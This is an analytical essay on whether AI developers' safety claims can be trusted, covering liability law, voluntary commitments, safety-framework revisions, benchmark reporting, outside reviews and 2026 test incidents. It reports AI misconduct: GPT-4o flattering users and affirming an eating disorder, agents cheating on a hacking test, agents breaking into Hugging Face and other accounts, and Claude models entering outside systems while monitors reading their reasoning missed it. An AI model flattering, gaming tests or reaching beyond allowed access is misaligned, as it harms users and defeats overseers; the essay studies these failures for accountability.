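Critics can object that punishing false safety claims encourages companies to make fewer safety claims. A lawyer who reviews a 300-page system card will see many statements that might later look false, and the easiest way to reduce the risk is to publish 30 pages instead. Companies would probably cut candid passages first. Anthropic, for example, wrote that its judgment about chemical and biological weapons was "much less clear" than before, which was useful to researchers but which future plaintiffs could quote against the company. Vague claims like "Our model is safe" would survive because they are hard to disprove, and they could make up more of what the public reads.

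SB 53 addresses the concern that liability for false statements will make developers say less. It exempts honest and reasonable mistakes, so a developer shouldn't have to delete a careful statement for fear that it might prove wrong. It also requires large developers to publish transparency reports, so they can't avoid liability by saying nothing. This requirement would be worth little without the ban on false statements, because developers could lie in the reports.

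Customers also give companies a reason to keep talking about safety. A hospital choosing between two models will ask about it, and a developer that refuses to answer may lose the sale. Some of the claims that companies stopped making would not be missed, because a claim that a company drops as soon as it might have to prove it probably wasn't worth much.

These are good reasons to doubt that companies would stop reporting on safety, but companies might still publish less detailed reports. SB 53 requires only summaries, which can be short. Its good-faith exception also doesn't apply in Florida or Arkansas, where a developer may face large penalties under ordinary consumer law for the same statement. So the objection is stronger against the states' lawsuits than against SB 53.

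### Rules that define claims in advance

OpenAI says it wants policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". A regulator could set such a policy by defining what safety claims mean before anyone makes them, as regulators have done for other products.

The mildest version is the FTC's Green Guides, which tell companies how the agency interprets environmental claims. They advise against unqualified general claims such as "eco-friendly", because consumers read more into them than a company can usually prove. Under the guides, a company may call a product "recyclable" without qualification only if at least 60 percent of the people or communities it sells to have access to a suitable recycling program. The guides aren't binding regulations, so the FTC must still prove that a company deceived people.

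A similar guide for AI could advise developers never to call a model "safe" without saying for whom and against which risks. It could also define "tested before release" to mean that the released version was the one tested, and "independently evaluated" to mean that the evaluator could publish bad results. None of this would require the FTC to decide how safe a model should be.

The Green Guides rely on research into how people understand environmental claims. Before the 2012 revision, the FTC commissioned an online survey of nearly 3,800 people. Many thought "green" products had specific benefits that the claim didn't mention, such as being made from recycled material, and about 27 percent thought such products had no negative environmental impact. Researchers could run similar surveys for AI fairly cheaply by showing people different safety claims and asking what they would trust the model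 to do. They might find that "safe" has no consistent meaning. The FTC had this problem with "sustainable" and declined to define the word.

American rules on prescription drug advertising go further by requiring a fair balance of benefits and risks. Television commercials must also state the major risks. The Food and Drug Administration now requires that statement in speech and on-screen text at the same time, partly because viewers in its own experiments understood the risks better that way. An equivalent rule for AI might have required OpenAI to mention wrong answers in the healthcare posts that Florida complains about.

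The difficulty is deciding which risks to mention. Drug advertisers take them from a label that the government approved after reviewing clinical trials, but no agency approves a label for a chatbot. A regulator could use the system card, but the developer writes it, and a company that tested less would have fewer risks to disclose. The rule would work much better if an outside auditor had checked the list. It could also fail if people stopped listening, as many already do when a drug commercial lists side effects.

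The EU's rules on food are the strictest of the three. A company may make a health claim about a food only if the claim is on an official list. For instance, it can say that calcium is needed for the maintenance of normal bones if the food contains enough calcium. The European Food Safety Authority reviews the scientific evidence, mainly studies in humans, before the European Commission decides whether to permit a claim. A company can refer to general good health only if it adds a specific permitted claim. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could advertise "Our model is safe" only if it also gave an approved result, such as a refusal rate on a named test.

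Consumer research has a smaller role in the EU's system. The legal test is whether an average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed and observant, would understand the claim. Under the law this is not a statistical test, so officials and judges can rely on their own judgment. That saves the cost of a survey, but it is risky for claims about AI, because officials who work on the technology may have forgotten how little most people know about it.

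Speed is a bigger problem. The EU passed its law in 2006 and adopted its main list, with 222 permitted claims, in 2012. Calcium's effect on bones didn't change in that time, but AI safety tests can become outdated in months, so a list that took six years would describe models that nobody uses. An American version would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration couldn't ban certain health claims for dietary supplements without considering whether a disclaimer would keep them from misleading people. A developer with an accurate but unlisted safety claim would have a similar argument.

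## Whether voluntary safeguards survive financial pressure

Even a precisely worded safety promise does little good if the company drops it once keeping it becomes expensive. Suppose a developer could release a model three weeks early by skipping a set of tests. It would gain G, the extra profit from those weeks. It could expect to lose qF + R, where q is the chance that a regulator catches and fines it, F is the fine, and R is the money it expects to lose through damaged trust, lost customers and lawsuits. If G is larger than qF + R, a company that cares only about money will skip the tests.

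The numbers below are hypothetical. The developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue, and a regulator has a 20 percent chance of catching it. The first column uses California's maximum fine for one violation, and the second uses the EU's maximum of 3 percent of yearly revenue.

| | $1 million fine | Fine of 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release (G) | $150 million | $150 million |
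| Fine (F) | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected fine (qF) | $0.2 million | $120 million |
| Lost trust, customers and lawsuits (R) | $60 million | $60 million |
| Net result of skipping the tests | $89.8 million gain | $30 million loss |

With the smaller fine, the developer profits from skipping the tests even if the regulator is certain to catch it. The fine would have to reach $450 million to deter it, which in California would take 450 violations. With the larger fine, the developer does better to wait and run the tests if the chance of getting caught is above 15 percent. But that fine is capped at 3 percent of revenue, and the developer would still skip the tests if it expected to be fined less than 2.25 percent.

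When fines are small, whether a developer keeps a voluntary safeguard depends almost entirely on how much skipping it would hurt the developer's reputation. That depends on people finding out, and most customers will never learn that a developer skipped an internal test. A developer weighing its own gains and losses also leaves out harm to other people, except when they sue. The gain from skipping a safeguard varies too, because a developer loses more by waiting when a rival is about to release a similar model.

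The comparison implies that companies will mostly keep promises that are cheap or help sell the product, and neglect those that are expensive and hard for outsiders to check. Executives don't really use a single formula to decide which promises to keep, though, and some sincerely care about safety.

### Which promises companies keep

The most direct evidence concerns the promises that companies made to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in 2024. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about 76 percent of the time, and the whole team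 resolved the disagreements.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, Anthropic had 80 and Apple came last with 13. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. Only Anthropic showed that it had a program to detect insider threats, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. (The paper gives the average for weight security as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure is consistent with the companies' individual scores.)

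This is roughly what we would expect from the comparison, but there is also an innocent explanation. Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and a company has a decent reason not to publish how it guards its weights. The scoring was also generous in places, giving full marks for watermarking images and audio to companies that don't make them. We also can't tell from the study whether a company acted because it had promised to or would have done so anyway.

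Most companies scored in both the 2024 index and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* did worse in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Harder indicators explain some of the decline. So does effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher. But a change in scoring can't explain why AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 and then stopped. The index measures only openness, so a company with poor safeguards could score well by describing them candidly.

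The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to grading safety. Seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public material and a survey of the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

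These grades are averages of expert opinion, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the panel disagreed. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group that disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The grades also don't certify how safely any model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. However, the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause depends much less on opinion, because anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones.

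### Rewriting the safety frameworks

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

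OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts in the industry. Presumably, if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm but still drive away customers. This reasoning is sensible in a single case, but Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which is understandable. If several developers adopted it, each could loosen its safeguards because another had, while keeping them slightly better than the worst developer's. OpenAI's leaders would also judge whether the conditions were met. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, they can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, although a board committee oversees those decisions.

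Anthropic went further in February 2026 by withdrawing its promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original 2023 policy required those safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

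Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favored growth over safety. It doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that called the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

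The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds an argument about collective action. If one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. By this argument, a pause greatly harms the company and may do little to help anyone else.

This is a serious argument, but Anthropic admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause at least applies only after a rival does something dangerous, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise in advance. Rivals that might have paused alongside Anthropic now have less reason to. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was harsher, saying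 that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. It also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them. It promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The public may learn more about Anthropic's risks than before, even though the company promises less about what it will do if those risks are too high.

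SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework still includes practices that go beyond current law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Encode's Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's legal document is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. If a court decided that only the legal document counts as the framework, a company could put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy that is not enforceable under SB 53.

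### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

Commercial pressure can also weaken a safeguard without any change to written policy. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it provided.

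OpenAI uses several reward signals to score its model's answers during reinforcement learning. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Such feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes that had looked harmless separately, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

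OpenAI's standard tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the new version. None of the release tests measured flattery, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the model was supposed to avoid it under the company's Model Spec.

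GPT‑4o's sycophancy was obvious by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI staff changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly.
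- It would add tests for flattery to its release process.
- It would give more weight to testers' impressions.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.
- It would announce small updates too, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI used people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so a version that pleased people in ways that were bad for them looked good at both stages. Approval also helps to keep subscribers, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anybody knowingly traded safety for money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was "concerning" that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

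In this case OpenAI's concern for its users and reputation was enough to make it withdraw the update within days. That was possible because flattery is easy to notice and people complained loudly. If an update had made the model slightly more willing to help with a pathogen, ordinary users probably would not have noticed.

### Going public

Selling shares to the public could make these financial pressures much stronger. Anthropic did so on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It was the largest initial public offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own offering, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026).

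Investors who pay high prices for AI companies expect extraordinary growth. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion in revenue in 2030 to justify even an earlier valuation of $965 billion. A safeguard that delays a launch or turns customers away makes such a target harder to reach.

A listing also raises the stakes on both sides of the comparison. If Anthropic's value fell by 1 percent, its shareholders would lose $15 billion, or 25 times the hypothetical European fine. G becomes enormous if investors punish the company for releasing a model late, as does R if they punish it for a safety scandal. Nobody knows yet which effect is larger, since Anthropic has been public for just over two weeks.

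SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* gives the optimistic view that a premium valuation for Anthropic would show other developers that the market prefers safety to speed. Such a valuation would be weak evidence of that, because investors may simply like Anthropic's revenue. In its prospectus, Anthropic treats its safety views partly as a financial risk, warning of "political backlash" and "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission against profit and protects those who choose safety, but doesn't require them to do so.

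The day before the offering, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for self-serving regulation.

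More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. The center added that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*.

A long list of signatures shows that many different people distrust Anthropic, but it isn't evidence about the company's safeguards. Some signatories also have ties to competitors, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI. "Weakened" fairly describes the change to the pause commitment, but "quietly" does not, since Anthropic announced the change in a long post with its reasons. The statement is also compatible with Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index, because ranking first among nine companies doesn't mean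 a company is safe.

Anthropic had already faced similar criticism in September, when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives" and the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October, Amodei gave a much fuller defense in a reply to Calvin.

### Safeguards that cost money

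Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but disadvantaged Anthropic. One was to hold back its Mythos-class models, which it first had in February 2026 but didn't make generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of cyber defense partners could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The lead did turn out to be short, since by October Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

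Amodei also said that Anthropic's biological safeguards were strict enough that rivals sometimes used them as a selling point against the company. His other examples include refusing to sell to companies based in China, supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and contributing 5 percent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

The company compiled this list itself, and Amodei acknowledged that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did. Amodei also conceded that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including a letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. The company later walked back the letter.

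Still, short-term profit doesn't easily explain all of these decisions. OpenAI has also given up, or at least postponed, revenue for safety. It halted the rollout of a new model in September 2026, and it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that its trial users had liked. But the companies' current leaders made these choices voluntarily, and they or their successors could choose differently next year.

Some safeguards also pay for themselves. The three most open companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, and IBM scored 95 out of 100. Perhaps business customers demand more information because they have regulators and lawyers of their own, though with only 13 companies in the index, the pattern may be a coincidence. The frontier developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The Foundation Model Transparency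 Index suggests that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, concern for their reputation will lead frontier developers to do about as much as their competitors do.

### Broken pledges and honest revisions

A safety policy has to change to stay useful, so a revision isn't proof of bad faith. Anthropic described its policy as a "living document" from the start, and it issued four further versions between February and July 2026. But a company can also present a broken promise as a revision, so outsiders need some way to tell the difference.

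One useful sign is whether outsiders can check a company's reason for weakening its safeguards. If OpenAI ever uses its clause about rivals and names the system that prompted it, others can test whether that system's safeguards are really worse. Anthropic's complaint about the political climate is true enough, but it could justify almost any weakening of its safeguards.

It also matters whether a company ever tightens its rules. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI gave itself more reasons to block a launch. But with GPT-5.3-Codex, it resolved an ambiguity in its framework in favor of releasing the model. One such decision may be reasonable, but a company that resolved every ambiguity that way would not really be bound by its framework.

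A company that abandons a pledge because its rivals won't make the same one should also want a law that binds them all. Anthropic does recommend in its policy that third parties decide whether every frontier developer's safety case is adequate. Its lobbying is less consistent. It supported SB 53 and says it argued for a stronger version. But the draft bill it circulated this year would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

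The most important evidence is what the company knew when it changed the rule. Dropping a commitment years before it could apply is different from dropping it when a model is about to trigger it. Anthropic said it was restructuring its policy "before we reach these higher levels". But by Amodei's account, it first had its Mythos-class models in February, the same month it withdrew the pause commitment. This may be a coincidence, and Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. To settle this, an outsider would need to see the test results Anthropic had on February 24 and the internal discussion of them.

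## Whether outsiders can check a developer's claims

An outsider who had those test results would still have to decide how much they prove. Audits and rules on marketing claims both assume that somebody can find out whether a claim is true. Claims about what a model can do are the easiest to check. Most safety claims are about what a model won't do, and a few weeks of good behavior prove little. Checking claims about training requires records that the developer keeps.

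### How a true score can mislead

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, a result verified by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 percent. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. Both companies could therefore truthfully advertise a win, OpenAI with its perfect score and Anthropic with its lead of almost nine points on the standard setup.

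An adapted setup can be fair. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. If ChatGPT works that way too, the adapted score may be a better guide to what customers get. But MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, objects that OpenAI's launch chart put this result beside those of older models that had run under less favorable conditions. Readers would naturally attribute the whole gap to better models. The setup alone added almost 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

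A score can also be accurate but measure something the customer doesn't need. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task, and that Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the test.

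Averages hide differences too. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index when it came out, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software. A company that chose its coding assistant by the overall score would have chosen the weaker one. Epoch's own tasks are similarly limited because they come from a single research group, and a law firm might rank the models differently.

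Developers also choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions there in private and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper, but publishing only the best of many scores does inflate the result. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Without any falsification, the highest score would be about 20 points above the true value on average.

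Sometimes the model, rather than the developer, cheats on a test. In the test that led to the Hugging Face hack, agents had to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, and that the company's grading software didn't check how they had found it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. A sudden run of successes on those 198 would have looked like a breakthrough to anyone who hadn't read the logs.

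A fair report of a score should therefore state:

- the exact version of the model, and whether customers can use it
- the setup, including tools, memory and any adapter, with the standard score alongside
- the time or money the model spent on each task
- how many versions and attempts the developer tried, and how it picked the one it reported
- the number of tasks and the margin of error
- who graded the answers, and how they looked for cheating and for test questions in the training data
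- whether rival models had the same conditions

Most of what outsiders need to know about a test fits in a footnote. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes the time per task. It reports 72.6 percent on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. With this kind of information, outsiders could repeat many tests themselves, but they couldn't count the developer's unpublished attempts. An auditor would need to read the test logs to do that.

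### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Customers have no comparable way to reproduce a company's judgment that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes 186 pages to make that judgment. On misalignment, it argues that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It also acknowledges that the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

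On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples left out of the public version, and did not inspect Anthropic's systems themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

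METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But METR thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

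Anthropic could summarize this review as "independent experts agree that the risk is low", which would be true but quite misleading. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the conclusion gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than three weeks after the review. The examples missing from the public report are just as important, because their absence gave its readers a better impression of Anthropic's monitoring than readers of the private report got, even though nothing in the public report was false.

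METR had much more access for its next reviews, which it published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of one estimate. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private report, its central estimate was just below 2, and it said that exceeding 2 seemed "plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference in numbers is trivial, but the public wording made an uncertain estimate sound like a finding.

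The public can't check METR's reasoning in much detail and has to decide whether to trust it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster, which is plausible because rivals would want to know how a competitor speeds up its research. METR was able to say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

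*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

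The last point is the most serious, because Anthropic chose to admit METR and could choose to stop. But METR called the company's main safety argument "far from adequate", which a captured reviewer would hardly have done. METR (2026) had also criticized the support for a conclusion in Anthropic's February report, and then published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the report. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese press that since October 15, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Six people can't watch everything at a company of that size, but they can now look for evidence that Anthropic didn't think to put in a report.

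### Incidents that went unnoticed

A developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about. In 2026, models under test repeatedly reached real systems outside their companies, and the companies' own disclosures show how long these incidents went undetected.

| Incident | Date | Discovery | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents get unintended internet access | May 26 | July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI |
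| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 16 or earlier | Hugging Face's own security work |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | April at the earliest | July 24 | A search of old test records |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | Anthropic was collecting records for METR |

OpenAI's alert came 54 days after the agents first got online. An internal team had seen disallowed internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't understand what those signs meant. OpenAI fixed some of the damage and resumed testing, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems within a week.

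The first public account was also incomplete. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the Hugging Face attack, and a week later it added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the same incident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. Those days cover the attack, but not the warning signs in May or the alert on July 19. An outside investigation limited to those dates could explain what the agents did without explaining why the company took so long to stop them.

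OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on July 23. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, in three incidents, in which Claude had entered an outside organization's systems. The earliest was at least twelve weeks old. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything, so waiting for victims to complain would not have worked.

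Random checks by an auditor probably wouldn't have worked either. If those six runs were the only bad ones, an auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,006 at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one. To find such rare events, auditors need software that searches every record, and some way to tell how much the software misses. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, including those of the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is decent evidence that the search works, though its designers knew what the four incidents looked like. An auditor could test the search more rigorously by planting disguised examples.

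Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access and said they believed it. After investigating further, it concluded that its models had explained away evidence that the targets were real, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident for a similar reason. The system reads the model's written reasoning, which led it to classify the incident as one where nothing real was at stake. A developer's claim that it monitors its models is therefore weak unless it also reports what share of known incidents its monitors catch.

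How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately turned on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. Anthropic's search had found such actions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or 0.004 percent, though those runs involved many models and mostly different conditions. A company could cite the smaller figure to call the behavior rare, and a critic could cite the larger one to call it common, so outsiders need to know the test conditions to judge either claim.

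The incident at the institute also shows that outside testing carries risks. The testers were government specialists with no product to sell, and their exercise still affected outsiders. If more organizations examine dangerous models, they will need the containment and monitoring that the developers lacked.

### What training records can prove

Claims about training are hard to check from outside the company but fairly easy from inside if the developer kept good records. A complete inventory of training data would contain the answers to most of the questions in California's AB 2013, separately for each dataset. An auditor could use it to confirm that the developer obtained a publisher's articles under a license, or removed a set of illegal images before training. The auditor could also check a promise not to train on business customers' files by tracing where those files went after upload.

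Claims that a model was not trained on something are harder to check. Searching the training data for a novel's exact text will find ordinary copies but may miss a translation or a long summary that another model wrote. The auditor also has to know that the inventory of training data is complete. Computing records help because the auditor can ask which datasets went into each training run.

Training logs record which answers the developer rewarded and how the model's behavior changed. When OpenAI went back over the logs of a run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, it found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during training, and that training had rewarded them. Such evidence could refute a developer's claim to have seen no warning signs in its records, or show that it hadn't looked.

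Even complete records may not explain a model's behavior. Anthropic examined models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series and couldn't find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. An auditor can reasonably certify what a developer put into a model but not what the model learned from it, so checking a claim such as "we trained it to be honest" still requires testing the finished model.

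### Whether auditors report what they find

All of this assumes that auditors tell the truth. The best evidence on how to get them to do so comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

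The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four main features:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a friendly one.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers returned to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
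4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution. The engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the audit readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly only where the new rules applied. The problem was the incentives, so choosing auditors of better character probably wouldn't have fixed it.

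Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, a moderate effect compared with how much pollution varies between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The experiment hadn't changed the pollution limits, so plants apparently cleaned up because the regulator was now likely to learn their true emissions and could punish serious violations.

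AI audits in Illinois will have the same conflict of interest, because developers will choose and pay their auditors. A regulator could copy the central fund and the repeat checks fairly easily. For example, a second team could rerun a sample of the first auditor's tests on the same version of the model.

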